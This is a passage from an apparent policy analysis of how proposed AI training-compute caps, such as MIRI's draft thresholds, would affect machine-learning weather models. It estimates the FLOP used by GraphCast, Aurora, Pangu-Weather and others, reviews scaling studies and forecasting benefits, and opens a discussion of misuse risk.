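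2. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations as predicting. This brings the main phase to 8.55 × 10^20 FLOP.
3. In the final phase, the developers made 11,000 updates on rollouts that grew from 2 steps to 12. This is as much work as 77,000 single-step updates, or another 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

The total is about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, only 5% of what the chips could have done at peak speed. GraphCast's network passes messages between the nodes of a mesh, so the chips spend most of their time moving numbers in and out of memory. Transformers such as Aurora mostly multiply large matrices, which AI chips do efficiently. When Yu and colleagues trained both models on H100s, GraphCast ran at about 1% of peak speed and Aurora at 37%, so Aurora performed 36 times as many operations per hour of chip time.

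GraphCast's training compute is twice MIRI's monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP if regulators assume peak speed, and about a tenth of it if they count operations. If they assume the utilization that Epoch AI calls typical, the estimate is between 6 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold.

MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities. Its example of 16 H100s taking 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP is correct only if every chip runs at full speed the whole time. That assumption is sensible for an inspector who knows only how many chips ran and for how long, because it can't underestimate the compute used. But it greatly overstates how much training an inefficient network has done. To count the actual operations, the inspector would have to see the code and the training schedule. Compute caps would then lose one of their attractions, which is that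 outsiders can check compliance without looking inside the model.

A model's operation count depends on whether repeated calculations are included. GraphCast's developers saved memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. Counting this repeated work adds roughly the computation of one more prediction per training example and raises the total to about 1.4 × 10^21 operations. This doesn't change GraphCast's legal position, but it could matter for a model closer to the compute threshold.

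### The best-known models and the thresholds

The table below gives two estimates of each model's training compute. The peak estimate assumes that every chip ran at full speed throughout. The other is a rough guess at the operations performed, based on Subramanian and colleagues' count for GraphCast and on assumed utilization for the other models.

| Model | Chips | Training time | FLOP at peak speed | Probable FLOP performed | Above 10^22? | Peak estimate as a share of 10^24 |
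|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet (2022 version) | 64 A100 | 16 hours | 1.1 × 10^21 | Below 6 × 10^20 | No | 0.1% |
| GenCast | 32 TPUv5 | 5 days | 3–6 × 10^21 | 1–3 × 10^21 | No | 0.3–0.6% |
| Aurora (pretraining only) | 32 A100 | 2.5 weeks | 1.5 × 10^22 | About 6 × 10^21 | Only at peak speed | 1.5% |
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4 | 4 weeks | 2.1 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^21 | Only at peak speed | 2% |
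| Pangu-Weather (each of four networks) | 192 V100 | 15 days | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^21 to 1.6 × 10^22 | At peak speed, and possibly in fact | 3% |

The figures for Aurora come from *Aurora* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024), an early description of the model, and exclude fine-tuning. The range for GenCast covers two versions of the TPUv5 chip with different speeds. The FourCastNet row is for the original model. FourCastNet 3 must have needed much more compute per example, because its developers trained it on 16 ensemble members at a time.

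Pangu-Weather's training compute is the hardest to estimate. *Pangu-Weather* (2022) reports about 15 days of training for each network on 192 V100s, an older Nvidia chip. At a typical utilization of 30 to 50%, that comes to between 9 × 10^21 and 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so even the operations performed might exceed 10^22. But when Yu and colleagues ran a reimplementation on H100s, it reached at most about 3% of peak speed. If the original was equally inefficient, it performed about 10^21. Epoch AI allows an error of up to a factor of three for its most confident estimates and up to a factor of ten for the next category. For weather models, the factor of ten seems more realistic.

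Some models outside the table used more chip time. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), the paper that introduced NeuralGCM, reports that training the highest-resolution version took three weeks on 256 TPU v4 chips. This is six times GraphCast's chip time, or 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP at peak speed. Part of NeuralGCM's training compute goes into a conventional physical solver, so a rule would have to specify whether those operations count.

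ECMWF's ensemble model, AIFS-CRPS, took 896 H100-days to train, according to figures collected in *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026). At an H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second, that would be 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Yu and colleagues measured the single-forecast version of AIFS at about 34 trillion operations per second. If the ensemble version trained at that speed, it used only about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, a thirtieth of the peak figure.

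Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one run. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, which predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Training all four would total 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at peak speed, but the developers trained each one separately. GraphCast's developers trained four versions on different ranges of years, so that they could test each on years outside its training data. Yu and colleagues used more than 430,000 GPU-hours for their whole study. If all of those hours were on H100s running at peak speed, the total would be 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, above the threshold for MIRI's ban, although no single run in the study came close to it. A cap on individual runs would not affect such projects. But if regulators added related runs together to stop developers from splitting a large one, they could accidentally restrict ordinary weather research.

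A ban at 10^24 would have stopped none of these individual models, even on the least favorable count. NeuralGCM reaches 13% of that level if its hardware is assumed to have run at peak speed, and the best-known models reach 3% or less. Such a ban could still affect future models if developers have good reason to train much larger ones.

### What more compute buys on ERA5

Two research groups published scaling studies of weather models in 2026. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, data and training compute. Language model developers use these curves to predict how well a large model will perform before they pay to train it.

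Subramanian and colleagues deliberately used a plain Swin transformer with few weather-specific features and trained it to predict ERA5 six hours ahead. They tested 15 model sizes, from 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, with compute budgets from 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 FLOP. For each budget, they compared small networks trained for a long time with large ones trained briefly, and fitted a curve to find the size with the lowest error.

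To save the compute needed to run each combination from scratch, the researchers trained each network at a constant learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. To measure a network's error at a given budget, they reduced the rate to zero over the last 5% of the updates, then resumed training from the point before the reduction. This worked at least as well as the usual schedule, and the main experiments took only about 4,000 GPU-hours.

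Over this range, error fell steadily as compute rose. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.584 and the best number of training examples to C^0.431, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 3.8 times as large and trains on about 2.7 times as many examples. At 6 × 10^19 FLOP, a network of 204 million parameters roughly matched GraphCast. Its training took about six hours on 32 A100s and used about an eighteenth as many operations as GraphCast's.

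Subramanian and colleagues then tested whether the trend would continue. They used the fitted curves to choose two larger networks and predict their errors:

| | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.25 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Parameters | 385 million | 1.24 billion |
| Passes through the training data | About 6 | About 14 |
| Result | Higher error than projected | Higher error than projected |

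The most likely reason is that the networks overfit, learning details of the training years that did not carry over to other years. Error on the training data kept falling, but error on held-out data did not fall as fast. Stronger measures against overfitting narrowed this gap for the larger network, but its error stayed above the projected level. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the limit is probably the amount and variety of the data.

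Extending their fitted law to 10^24 FLOP gives a network of about 43 billion parameters that would pass through the training data roughly 190 times. The larger test fell short after 14 passes, so there seems to be little reason to train such a network. A smaller network might tolerate more repetition. Pangu-Weather's accuracy was still improving after 100 passes, when its developers ran out of budget. But a smaller network also uses less compute per pass, and the 385-million-parameter network would need about 20,000 passes to reach 10^24 FLOP.

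The study covers only one type of network, trained to give a single forecast, and Subramanian and colleagues say that networks trained to produce ensembles may scale differently. Low error six hours ahead also doesn't guarantee a good ten-day forecast. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, used the same network and training setup but measured error over rollouts of up to ten days. They found that the overall error can follow a neat scaling law while many individual variables do badly late in the forecast. For many variables, errors grew fastest during the first day, but for geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces, growth sped up for several days before it slowed. Overall loss may therefore fall without any improvement in the variable a forecaster cares about.

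Yu and colleagues compared five designs using the same ERA5 variables, resolution and loss. Subramanian and colleagues report that the largest budgets in their study were about 10^18 FLOP, with less than one full pass through the data.

For each design, they fitted a curve of the form

loss = α × D^(−β),

where D is the amount of training data processed. Aurora had the highest β, at 0.51, so ten times as much data cut its loss by a factor of about 3.2. The spherical FourCastNet had the lowest, at 0.34, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.2. With a fixed amount of compute, more data generally reduced error more than additional parameters did.

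Repetition may explain why this appears to conflict with Subramanian and colleagues' finding that the best model size grows somewhat faster than the number of examples. Nearly every example in Yu and colleagues' runs was new, whereas Subramanian and colleagues' larger runs repeated the same years many times, and an example improves a model less on the sixth pass than on the first. Both studies are consistent with new data being valuable and with ERA5 offering little further improvement to very large models.

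The two teams also disagree about network shape. Yu and colleagues favor wide, shallow networks. Subramanian and colleagues found width and depth largely interchangeable except at extremes, with a slight preference for depth, and suggest that their simpler network or larger compute budgets may explain the difference. Some of Yu and colleagues' comparisons used very small networks, such as versions of GraphCast with 1.6 million parameters. For a cap, the disagreement is mainly a reason to be cautious about extrapolating to 10^24 FLOP, since a basic design rule can apparently change between 10^18 and 6 × 10^19 FLOP.

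### How well small models do

Training a good forecasting model now takes little compute. Cheon trained an ensemble system, Sonny-ENS, in 2.7 GPU-days on an A40, an older data-center chip. Cheon converts this to 1.4 A100-days, which is less than 4 × 10^19 FLOP even at peak speed. That is about 1/260 of MIRI's monitoring threshold and 1/26,000 of its ban threshold.

Sonny-ENS consists of three networks with 68.9 million parameters each. To produce different ensemble members, it randomly switches off parts of the networks during the forecast. In tests on 2022 data, it scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and forecast time, and better than the operational version of GenCast on 69%.

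The comparison favors Sonny-ENS because it started from ERA5, while the operational systems started from analyses available at the time. When Cheon started Sonny-ENS from an operational analysis, its first-day error score rose by 9 to 14%, though the difference nearly disappeared after ten days. Sonny-ENS also uses a 1.5-degree grid (about 170 km at the equator). Cheon scored every system on that grid, so the scores reflect little of the finer detail in GenCast's quarter-degree forecasts.

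Still, the gains from using much more training compute look modest. GenCast and the model behind WeatherNext 2 each used more than 100 times as much as Sonny-ENS. GenCast's average error score was 2.8% lower than that of Sonny-ENS when both started from ERA5, and the WeatherNext 2 model's was 6.3% lower in 2022. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM took 1,280 TPU-days to train and scored slightly worse than Sonny-ENS on the targets they shared.

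Choices other than scale also affected accuracy. In tests with a small version of the model, using a more common algorithm to update the parameters raised the error by 3.3%. Leaving out the final training on rollouts raised the probabilistic error score by 2.8%. If a cap ever limited weather developers, they could make up part of the loss with better methods. These results weaken the claim that good forecasting in general depends on training runs near 10^24 FLOP, though large models may still be useful, especially for fine detail or rare events.

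### Why larger runs might still come

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from national laboratories. Subramanian and colleagues note that weather models have grown to around 100 billion parameters, with examples such as AERIS, from Argonne National Laboratory, and ORBIT and ORBIT-2, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The largest version of ORBIT has 113 billion parameters, almost 90 times as many as Microsoft's Aurora.

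AERIS's developers report sustaining about 10^19 operations per second on Argonne's supercomputer, which is confusingly also called Aurora. A machine that kept up this speed would reach the banned level after

10^24 ÷ 10^19 = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. It would pass the monitored threshold in 17 minutes. Even at a tenth of the speed, 10^18 operations per second, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take less than 12 days. Laboratories can sustain such speeds in a short test, though, so the figures show what they could do and not how much compute they have used to train a forecasting model.

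A weather laboratory could cross the cap. MIRI estimates that this would cost about a million dollars, which a large public agency could afford. Whether a laboratory would want to depends on data and on what the model is for.

Finer grids are one reason a weather model could exceed the cap. Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of points the model has to process. Subramanian and colleagues' largest run used a quarter-degree grid and 2.25 × 10^21 FLOP. If compute grows in proportion to the number of grid points, the same network trained on the same number of examples would need about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP at a tenth of a degree. With points 1 km apart, it would need nearly 800 times the original amount, or about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would exceed the cap.

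The obstacle is again the shortage of fine-grained data. Aurora's developers got around it by pretraining on a coarser grid, and other developers could do the same to limit the compute that fine resolution requires. However, MIRI's draft might count the later training on the finer grid as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP rather than 10^24.

Ensemble training can also multiply the compute required. Training a network on the continuous ranked probability score takes at least two forecasts per example, and FourCastNet 3 used 16 in its first stage. If the billion-parameter network on the tenth-degree grid also produced 16 members per example, it would need about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on rollouts of four steps instead of one could bring this to about 9 × 10^23, just below the ban. These estimates are rough, and a sensible developer would save the most compute-intensive settings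 for a short final stage. But a model could approach the cap through ordinary technical decisions. Running a large ensemble after training would not count toward the cap, which covers only training compute.

Training on raw observations and new simulations, as some developers already do, could remove the limit that Subramanian and colleagues found. If that limit comes from a lack of varied data, making models larger might improve forecasts again once developers have more. The size of the improvement is still unknown because both scaling studies used only ERA5 data.

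### A cap that falls over time

The weather models could stay the same size and still become illegal if the cap came down. To offset the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that MIRI cites, regulators would have to lower the cap by the same factor each year:

cap after t years = 10^24 ÷ 3^t.

The ban threshold would fall to 10^22 in about 4.2 years (3^t = 100). The ban would then apply to Aurora, GraphCast and each of Pangu-Weather's networks if regulators calculated compute by assuming peak speed. If they counted operations instead, GraphCast would stay below the threshold for about six years and Sonny-ENS for more than nine. The monitored threshold would presumably fall from 10^22 to 10^20 over the same 4.2 years, and nearly every model in the first table would then need approval.

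MIRI's draft lets the parties change the thresholds as needed instead of setting a schedule like this. Its restrictions on AI research are meant to slow the algorithmic progress that would make lower thresholds necessary. The cap might therefore fall more slowly than threefold a year, but it might also have to fall faster, since MIRI says more recent data suggest a much quicker trend. At tenfold a year, the drop from 10^24 to 10^22 would take two years.

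The calculation also assumes that weather developers won't become more efficient, which seems wrong. Subramanian and colleagues matched GraphCast with about an eighteenth of its operations, three to four years after Google introduced it. The number of operations needed therefore fell by a factor of between 2 and 2.6 a year. If that continued while the cap fell threefold a year, the cap would take more than a decade to close a hundredfold gap with what a model of fixed quality needs.

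One comparison between two models is weak evidence of a trend. Developers want better forecasts and would probably use some of the saved compute to improve them. The draft's research restrictions might also prevent developers from using more efficient methods. Even so, a falling cap threatens current forecasting less than the threefold figure alone suggests.

### Which limits would bind

Today, the only limit that would affect the models in the first table is the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and it would affect some of them only because of how regulators count compute. Developers of the affected models would have to file a declaration, wait for approval and accept some monitoring. If this proved too burdensome, the simplest remedy might be for regulators to count the operations actually performed, provided the developer is willing to show its code. GraphCast would then avoid these requirements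 without a special category for weather models.

None of the models with compute figures here reaches the ban at 10^24, and developers who train only on ERA5 have little reason to use that much compute. The ban could bind on global models with a grid of a few kilometers, large ensemble models, or models that learn from much more varied data. National laboratories already have machines that could train such models. The separate post-training limit of 10^23 could bind sooner if developers continue to pretrain on coarse data and fine-tune on fine grids.

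Higher thresholds leave weather models much more room. At 10^19 operations per second, a training run would take about 12 days to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about 116 days to reach the 10^26 operations set in the former US executive order. Neither threshold prohibits training above it, and the EU's would not normally apply to a weather model.

So the first premise of the argument is false for now if the cap is a ban at 10^24. It could become true within a few years, but only if very large weather models forecast well enough to be worth training.

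## What weather models deliver and what a cap would cost

The second premise of the argument for an exemption is that a compute cap would harm forecasting enough to cause large losses of life or money. A cap would do serious harm only if the models it blocked were much better than those people could still use and train. AI weather models have an impressive record, but that record comes from existing models, which would remain available under a cap on new training.

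### Early results against physics-based forecasts

Developers usually compare their models with ECMWF's forecasts, the accepted standard. They count targets, where each target is one quantity at one height and one forecast time, such as the temperature 5 km up three days ahead. These are the results that made the first models famous:

| Model | Compared with | Share of targets on which the AI model did better |
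|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | ECMWF's best single forecast | 90% |
| GenCast | ECMWF's ensemble | 97.4% |
| Aurora, weather at a tenth of a degree | ECMWF's best single forecast | 92% |
| Aurora, air pollution | Europe's air-quality forecasting system | 74%, including ties |

The percentages measure how often a model won but not by how much, so a model that was 1% better on every target would score 100%. At a resolution of a quarter of a degree, Aurora also beat both GraphCast and the physics-based forecast on more than 91% of targets. A later version of the Aurora paper, *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, also reports that the model outperformed operational forecasts of ocean waves and cyclone tracks.

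Bodnar and colleagues tested Aurora's air pollution forecasts on six months of 2022 against those of the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service, which simulates hundreds of chemical reactions. Aurora's error was no more than 20% above the service's on 95% of targets. But at twelve hours ahead, it did worse than the service on all pollutants in the lower atmosphere, where people breathe. That comparison may have been unfair to Aurora, because the forecasts were scored against the service's own analysis, which few measurements correct near the ground.

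AI models are also much cheaper to run. ECMWF's ten-day forecast took about 65 minutes on 352 computers with 36 processor cores each. Aurora needs 1.1 seconds on one A100 chip for each hour of forecast. Bodnar and colleagues call this a 5,000-fold speedup, but their comparison treats one AI chip as equal to one conventional computer and leaves out the work of producing the analysis Aurora starts from. Even so, running Aurora is affordable for a weather service that could never buy a supercomputer like ECMWF's.

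### Forecasting in 2026

Weather services now use AI models every day. ECMWF put its AI ensemble into operation in July 2025, and an AI version of the main American ensemble followed in December (Lowry 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's cyclone model in its official forecasts in 2025 (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, NPR).

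WeatherNext 3 removes one disadvantage of the older models, their coarse output, by predicting surface conditions every hour on a tenth-degree grid. Rasp and colleagues report that it forecasts rainfall better than earlier global models of either kind. Google announced in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) that the forecasts were already in Search, Maps and the Gemini chatbot.

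In August 2026, Google also open-sourced its cyclone model. The model predicts a storm's track and intensity up to 15 days ahead, according to Washenko (2026), in *Google open-sources an AI model*. Google DeepMind claims in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that the model can give an extra day of warning. Such a claim normally means that a five-day forecast is about as accurate as an older system's four-day forecast. Whether people get an extra day to evacuate depends on when officials act on the forecast.

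Hurricane forecasts are the best public test of these models, because they are issued before anyone knows the outcome. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that Google's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks in 2025 better than any other model, and better than the Hurricane Center's official forecast at nearly every range. The model kept its lead in 2026. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) cites figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, which show that the model's five-day track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% up to September 6.

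NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms in the Atlantic but only one hurricane, Isaias, in October. The September 2026 figures therefore cover only Pacific storms and Atlantic storms below hurricane strength. Forecasters at the center also deliberately sacrifice some accuracy to avoid sudden shifts between updates, since an evacuation order is hard to reverse. Google's model, by contrast, shifted erratically in its early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii.

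The AI models forecast Isaias well. Conventional models first predicted that it would head toward southeastern Louisiana, but it hit the Florida Panhandle as a Category 2 storm. A preliminary analysis by the company HurriLab, which Lowry reports, found that Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The American and European physics-based ensembles predicted landfall a day or more too late. But the center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that the official blend of models predicted the storm's strength better than Google's model did.

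### The claim of useful six-week forecasts

Small errors in a forecast's starting state grow, and after about two weeks they overwhelm the forecast for any particular day. In October 2026, several outlets reported that a new method had gotten past this limit. Paul (2026), in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, presented the method as a challenge to fifty years of chaos theory. Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, wrote for MIT that it doubled accuracy in that two-to-six-week range.

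The research behind these reports is narrower. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, forecast averages over whole weeks, and only for days 19 to 25 and 26 to 32. They did not test weeks five and six. Their method corrects the output of an existing model:

1. An ensemble from another model gives, for each place, the chance that the week's temperature, rainfall or pressure will fall into each of five ranges. Historically, each range is equally likely.
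2. One correction removes the average error that the model has made in that place and season over the past 20 years.
3. A second correction uses regression to combine the forecast with recent weather and the historical average.
4. The final forecast is the average of the two corrected versions.

Guan and colleagues measure skill as

1 − (error score of the forecast ÷ error score of the historical frequencies),

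so 0 is no better than quoting the historical odds and 1 is perfect. ECMWF's six-week AI model had an average skill of 0.03 in 2025, and the correction doubled it. With five equally likely ranges, the historical odds have an expected error score of 0.8. A skill of 0.06 lowers this to about 0.75, and a perfect forecast would score zero. The improvement is real, but nobody could plan a wedding around it.

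ECMWF's physics-based model already beat historical averages for temperature and pressure once forecasters applied their usual correction, with skill scores between 0.06 and 0.11. The claim that forecasts now do this for the first time is therefore also too strong. The new method raised the ECMWF model's temperature skill by 26 to 37%. The gain for rainfall matters more, because the model had almost no skill there after the usual correction.

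The best evidence comes from ECMWF's live forecasting contest. From September to November 2025, a version of the method came first for every variable in both forecast weeks, ahead of 34 teams and the corrected models of six forecasting centers. Its skill for rainfall was 0.06 to 0.07, while all six centers' models did worse than the historical odds. One of the paper's authors also co-wrote ECMWF's description of the contest, but entrants submitted their forecasts before the weather happened, which leaves little room for favoritism. Tests on the years 2016 to 2024 also showed gains in most places.

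Published criticism of the paper is hard to find so far, but ECMWF describes the field more cautiously than the headlines do. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced in December that the center had begun experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead, which match its physics-based ensemble from week two to week six. It calls forecasts for week four "highly uncertain" and says they show a shift in the odds. Skill at this range comes largely from a few events a year, so one good season is weak evidence that a model is skillful.

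A small shift in the odds can still be useful to a grain trader or a power company that makes many decisions based on them. It may also help with disasters. For 88 severe floods, the correction raised the skill of ECMWF's forecasts by 86 to 150%, from starting values between 0.04 and 0.07.

The method is relevant to compute caps because fitting it takes so little compute. The regression has five weights for each place and each boundary between ranges. Fitting it to 10,000 past dates would take roughly 10^11 FLOP, about a hundred-billionth of MIRI's monitored threshold. The AI models that supply some of its input need far more compute, but ECMWF's six-week model uses a coarser grid than its ten-day model, one degree instead of a quarter degree.

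### Where the models fail

AI models have often been bad at predicting how strong a hurricane will get. A reanalysis with grid points 30 km apart smooths out the violent winds around a storm's center, so a model trained on it learns to predict storms that are too weak. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks well, but its intensity forecasts were worse than simple historical averages. Lowry reports that ECMWF introduced a light correction in August 2026 that cut the error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season, though so far it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble. Google's model has about matched the official intensity forecasts.

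Other storms show a similar weakness. Bodnar and colleagues compare Aurora with the analysis of Storm Ciarán, which hit northwestern Europe in November 2023. At midnight on November 2, Aurora's strongest wind was 32.6 meters per second, compared with 35.2 in the analysis. Twelve hours earlier, the figures were 24.5 and 28.6.

The forecasts can also be physically inconsistent. In the atmosphere, wind and pressure constrain each other, and physics-based models enforce this through their equations. An AI model can forecast a plausible hurricane track with winds that don't fit the pressure at the center. In *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Bonavita (2024) found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts lacked the consistency between wind and pressure. He attributes part of the model's accuracy advantage to the same smoothness that makes its weather unrealistic.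 Newer ensemble models avoid much of this smoothing, so his evidence applies mainly to the first generation of AI models.

AI weather models have more difficulty with unprecedented events. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of FourCastNet trained on ERA5 with all Category 3 to 5 cyclones removed. They forecast ordinary weather as well as before but could not forecast Category 5 storms. When strong storms were removed from only one ocean basin, the model retained some skill there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. The models therefore seem able to generalize across regions, but not to storms stronger than any in their training data. Training longer on the same records would not add the missing storms.

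Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, started three AI models from simulated states of a world 2.9 °C warmer. The short forecasts were still skillful, which suggests that day-to-day weather will still follow the patterns the models learned. But two of the models drifted back toward the cooler climate of their training data. This drift hardly matters for a ten-day forecast, because developers can retrain the models as the climate warms, but it would undermine a fifty-year simulation. For now, the case for an exemption has to rest mainly on weather forecasts, because the benefits of learned climate models are still largely projected.

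### Effects on lives, farming and money

Forecasts help people only if they change what people do. The best evidence on whether they prevent deaths comes from ordinary heat and cold. In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) matched twelve years of American death records with temperature forecasts. More people died when the forecast had been too mild, presumably because they had not prepared. From this measured effect, the paper projects that forecasts 50% more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year in the United States.

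The main measured benefit of better hurricane forecasts is financial. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, estimate that forecast improvements since 2007 reduced the total cost of a US hurricane by 19%, or $5 billion on average. When forecasts understate the wind, people spend too little on protection and more on rebuilding. Most of the improvement in forecasts came before AI models were in use.

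Farmers in poor countries have fewer ways to recover from a bad season, so a forecast may be worth more to them. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of forecasts of the monsoon's start in 250 Indian villages. Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted less land. Those whose forecast was better than they had expected spent more on seed, fertilizer and other inputs. In 2025, the Indian government sent 38 million farmers monsoon forecasts made with NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AI model, according to the University of Chicago. That figure doesn't measure how the forecasts affected harvests.

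Claims about the value of longer forecasts rest mostly on case studies and hopes. Winn suggests that earlier warning of the February 2021 storms in Texas, when at least 246 people died, could have given officials time to bring in more natural gas. Guan and colleagues cite the 2018 floods in Kenya, which seasonal forecasts missed but forecasts made a few weeks ahead predicted in time for people to prepare. They also concede that the evidence for the value of such forecasts is often limited to isolated cases.

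No study seems to have measured how many deaths AI weather models have prevented. Measuring this would be difficult because official forecasters blend AI models with older ones, and nobody knows what they would have told the public without the AI. But if better forecasts generally save lives, and AI models have improved forecasts, it is reasonable to think that the models already save some lives.

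### What the next model would add

None of these benefits would disappear under a cap on new training, because people could go on using existing models. The cost of a cap at any moment is

value of the best forecasts without the cap − value of the best forecasts with it.

If a cap blocked ECMWF's next model, ECMWF would still have its current one, so the loss is the difference in value between the two. Subtracting the value of forecasts without AI instead would greatly overstate that loss.

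A cap on training compute would leave forecasters with more than old AI models. Physics-based forecasting involves no training, so a cap would not restrict it at any resolution. Developers could also keep improving small models, correct existing ones as Guan and colleagues do, and gather better observations. Boucher cites an estimate that better starting conditions could extend useful forecasts by more days than better models could.

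A crude calculation gives some idea of what is at stake. In Cheon's tests, the model behind WeatherNext 2 had an average error 6.3% lower than that of the far smaller Sonny-ENS. Suppose that a cap cost forecasters an improvement of that size, and that lives saved rise in proportion to accuracy. By Shrader and colleagues' estimate, the loss would be

2,200 × 6.3 ÷ 50 ≈ 280 lives a year in the United States.

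The worldwide figure could be several times higher. The calculation combines global ensemble scores with local next-day temperature forecasts, and part of the 6.3% came from better methods rather than compute, so the result is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. It still suggests that even a small gain in accuracy is worth having. Someone who thinks that a cap prevents human extinction would still consider a few hundred deaths a year a small harm in comparison.

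**A cap at 10^22 FLOP** would mostly delay new models, because in MIRI's draft this is only the threshold for monitoring. If a new model would save 280 lives a year and approval took three months, the delay would mean a one-time loss of about 70 lives. More lives would be lost if approval were refused, or if the process were so slow that developers stopped applying.

An outright ban at 10^22 would matter more, and its effect would depend on how regulators counted compute. If they counted the operations performed, developers could still train new versions of GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora and probably ECMWF's ensemble. If they assumed chips ran at peak speed, ECMWF could not retrain its ensemble from scratch.

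Retraining matters because a frozen model slowly gets worse as weather centers change their analyses, satellites fail or improve, and the climate warms. Bodnar and colleagues describe how frequent updates to the European pollution system change the data a model has to work with. Under a cap, developers could fine-tune existing models, if the rule allowed it, or switch to designs that use chips more efficiently. Matching GraphCast's accuracy, at least, no longer takes anything near 10^22 FLOP.

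The limit would mainly restrict fine detail, since training a large network on a tenth-degree grid could exceed it. Fine detail helps forecast local temperatures and strong winds, which affect people most directly. Training on a coarse grid first would recover some of it. A ban at 10^22 would therefore hold back forecasts within a few years, but much less than the record of AI forecasting as a whole suggests.

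A cap on training runs at 10^24 FLOP would probably have almost no effect on weather models today, because developers who train on ERA5 have little reason to use that much compute. The big improvements between 2022 and 2026 apparently did not need runs of this size, and some of the latest came from light corrections that take hardly any compute to train.

Future models could exceed the cap, but if it stayed fixed, algorithmic progress would make much of the loss temporary. Suppose a valuable model needs 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap. If the compute needed for a given accuracy fell by a factor of 2 to 2.6 a year, as the comparison with GraphCast suggests, developers could train an equally good model within the cap after 2.4 to 3.3 years. If regulators lowered the cap over the same period, or if research restrictions slowed algorithmic progress, the wait would be longer and might never end.

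The best objection to this reasoning is that nobody has trained a weather model at 10^24 FLOP on varied observations, so nobody knows what it could do. Lowry told NPR that AI hurricane models now make advances in a year that used to take a decade or more, and few meteorologists in 2021 would have predicted that. A very large model might learn to predict hurricane intensity or sudden floods far better than today's models do, or it might only improve the average score by 1%. A ban would block the experiment that could settle the question, so people could miss out on large benefits without ever knowing it.

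## How weather models could be misused

The third premise of the argument for an exemption is that a larger weather model would give someone who wants to cause harm little beyond what existing forecasts and tools already provide. Even a forecast that is useful for causing harm adds almost nothing if the same person could get an equally good one for free.

### Uplift and severity

Uplift is how much a model adds to what someone could already do without it. For any one kind of misuse,

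misuse hazard = uplift × severity,

where uplift is the increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds and severity is the harm if it does. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people, and a better forecast raises its chance of success from 10% to 10.1%. The forecast then adds one expected death per attempt. If it raised the chance to 30%, it would add 200.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies a similar test to openly released AI models. It finds that they add little risk for one kind of misuse and considerable risk for another, so each kind needs its own estimate. Researchers can measure uplift by comparing how people perform with and without a model. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of weapons and cyberattacks usually compare a model's output with what people can find on the internet. Nobody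 seems to have published such a study for a weather model, so any estimate has to rest on what the models do and what is already public.

The best model that people could still use or train under the cap is the baseline for judging both the benefits of an exemption and its uplift for misuse. If small models forecast nearly as well as large ones, an exemption saves few lives but also gives little help to anyone who wants to misuse a forecast.

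### Military planning

Commanders use forecasts to decide when to fly, sail or attack. An official quoted by Air Force Times (2022) said that weather can be "a huge determiner of success or failure" in military operations. Civilian models can be used for this purpose without modification, because pilots and generals need the same wind and cloud forecasts as civilians.

Large armed forces already have their own weather services. The American one supplies both the military and intelligence agencies (Albon, 2025, *For Air Force weather experts, the cloud is the future*). In 2021, the Air Force gave Tomorrow.io a $19.3 million contract to support radar-equipped weather satellites, and launched a forecasting supercomputer with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It has been slower to adopt AI. *AI/ML for Earth System observations, data assimilation, predictions and services* (U.S. Air Force, 2024)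 describes adoption as promising but "still in its infancy".

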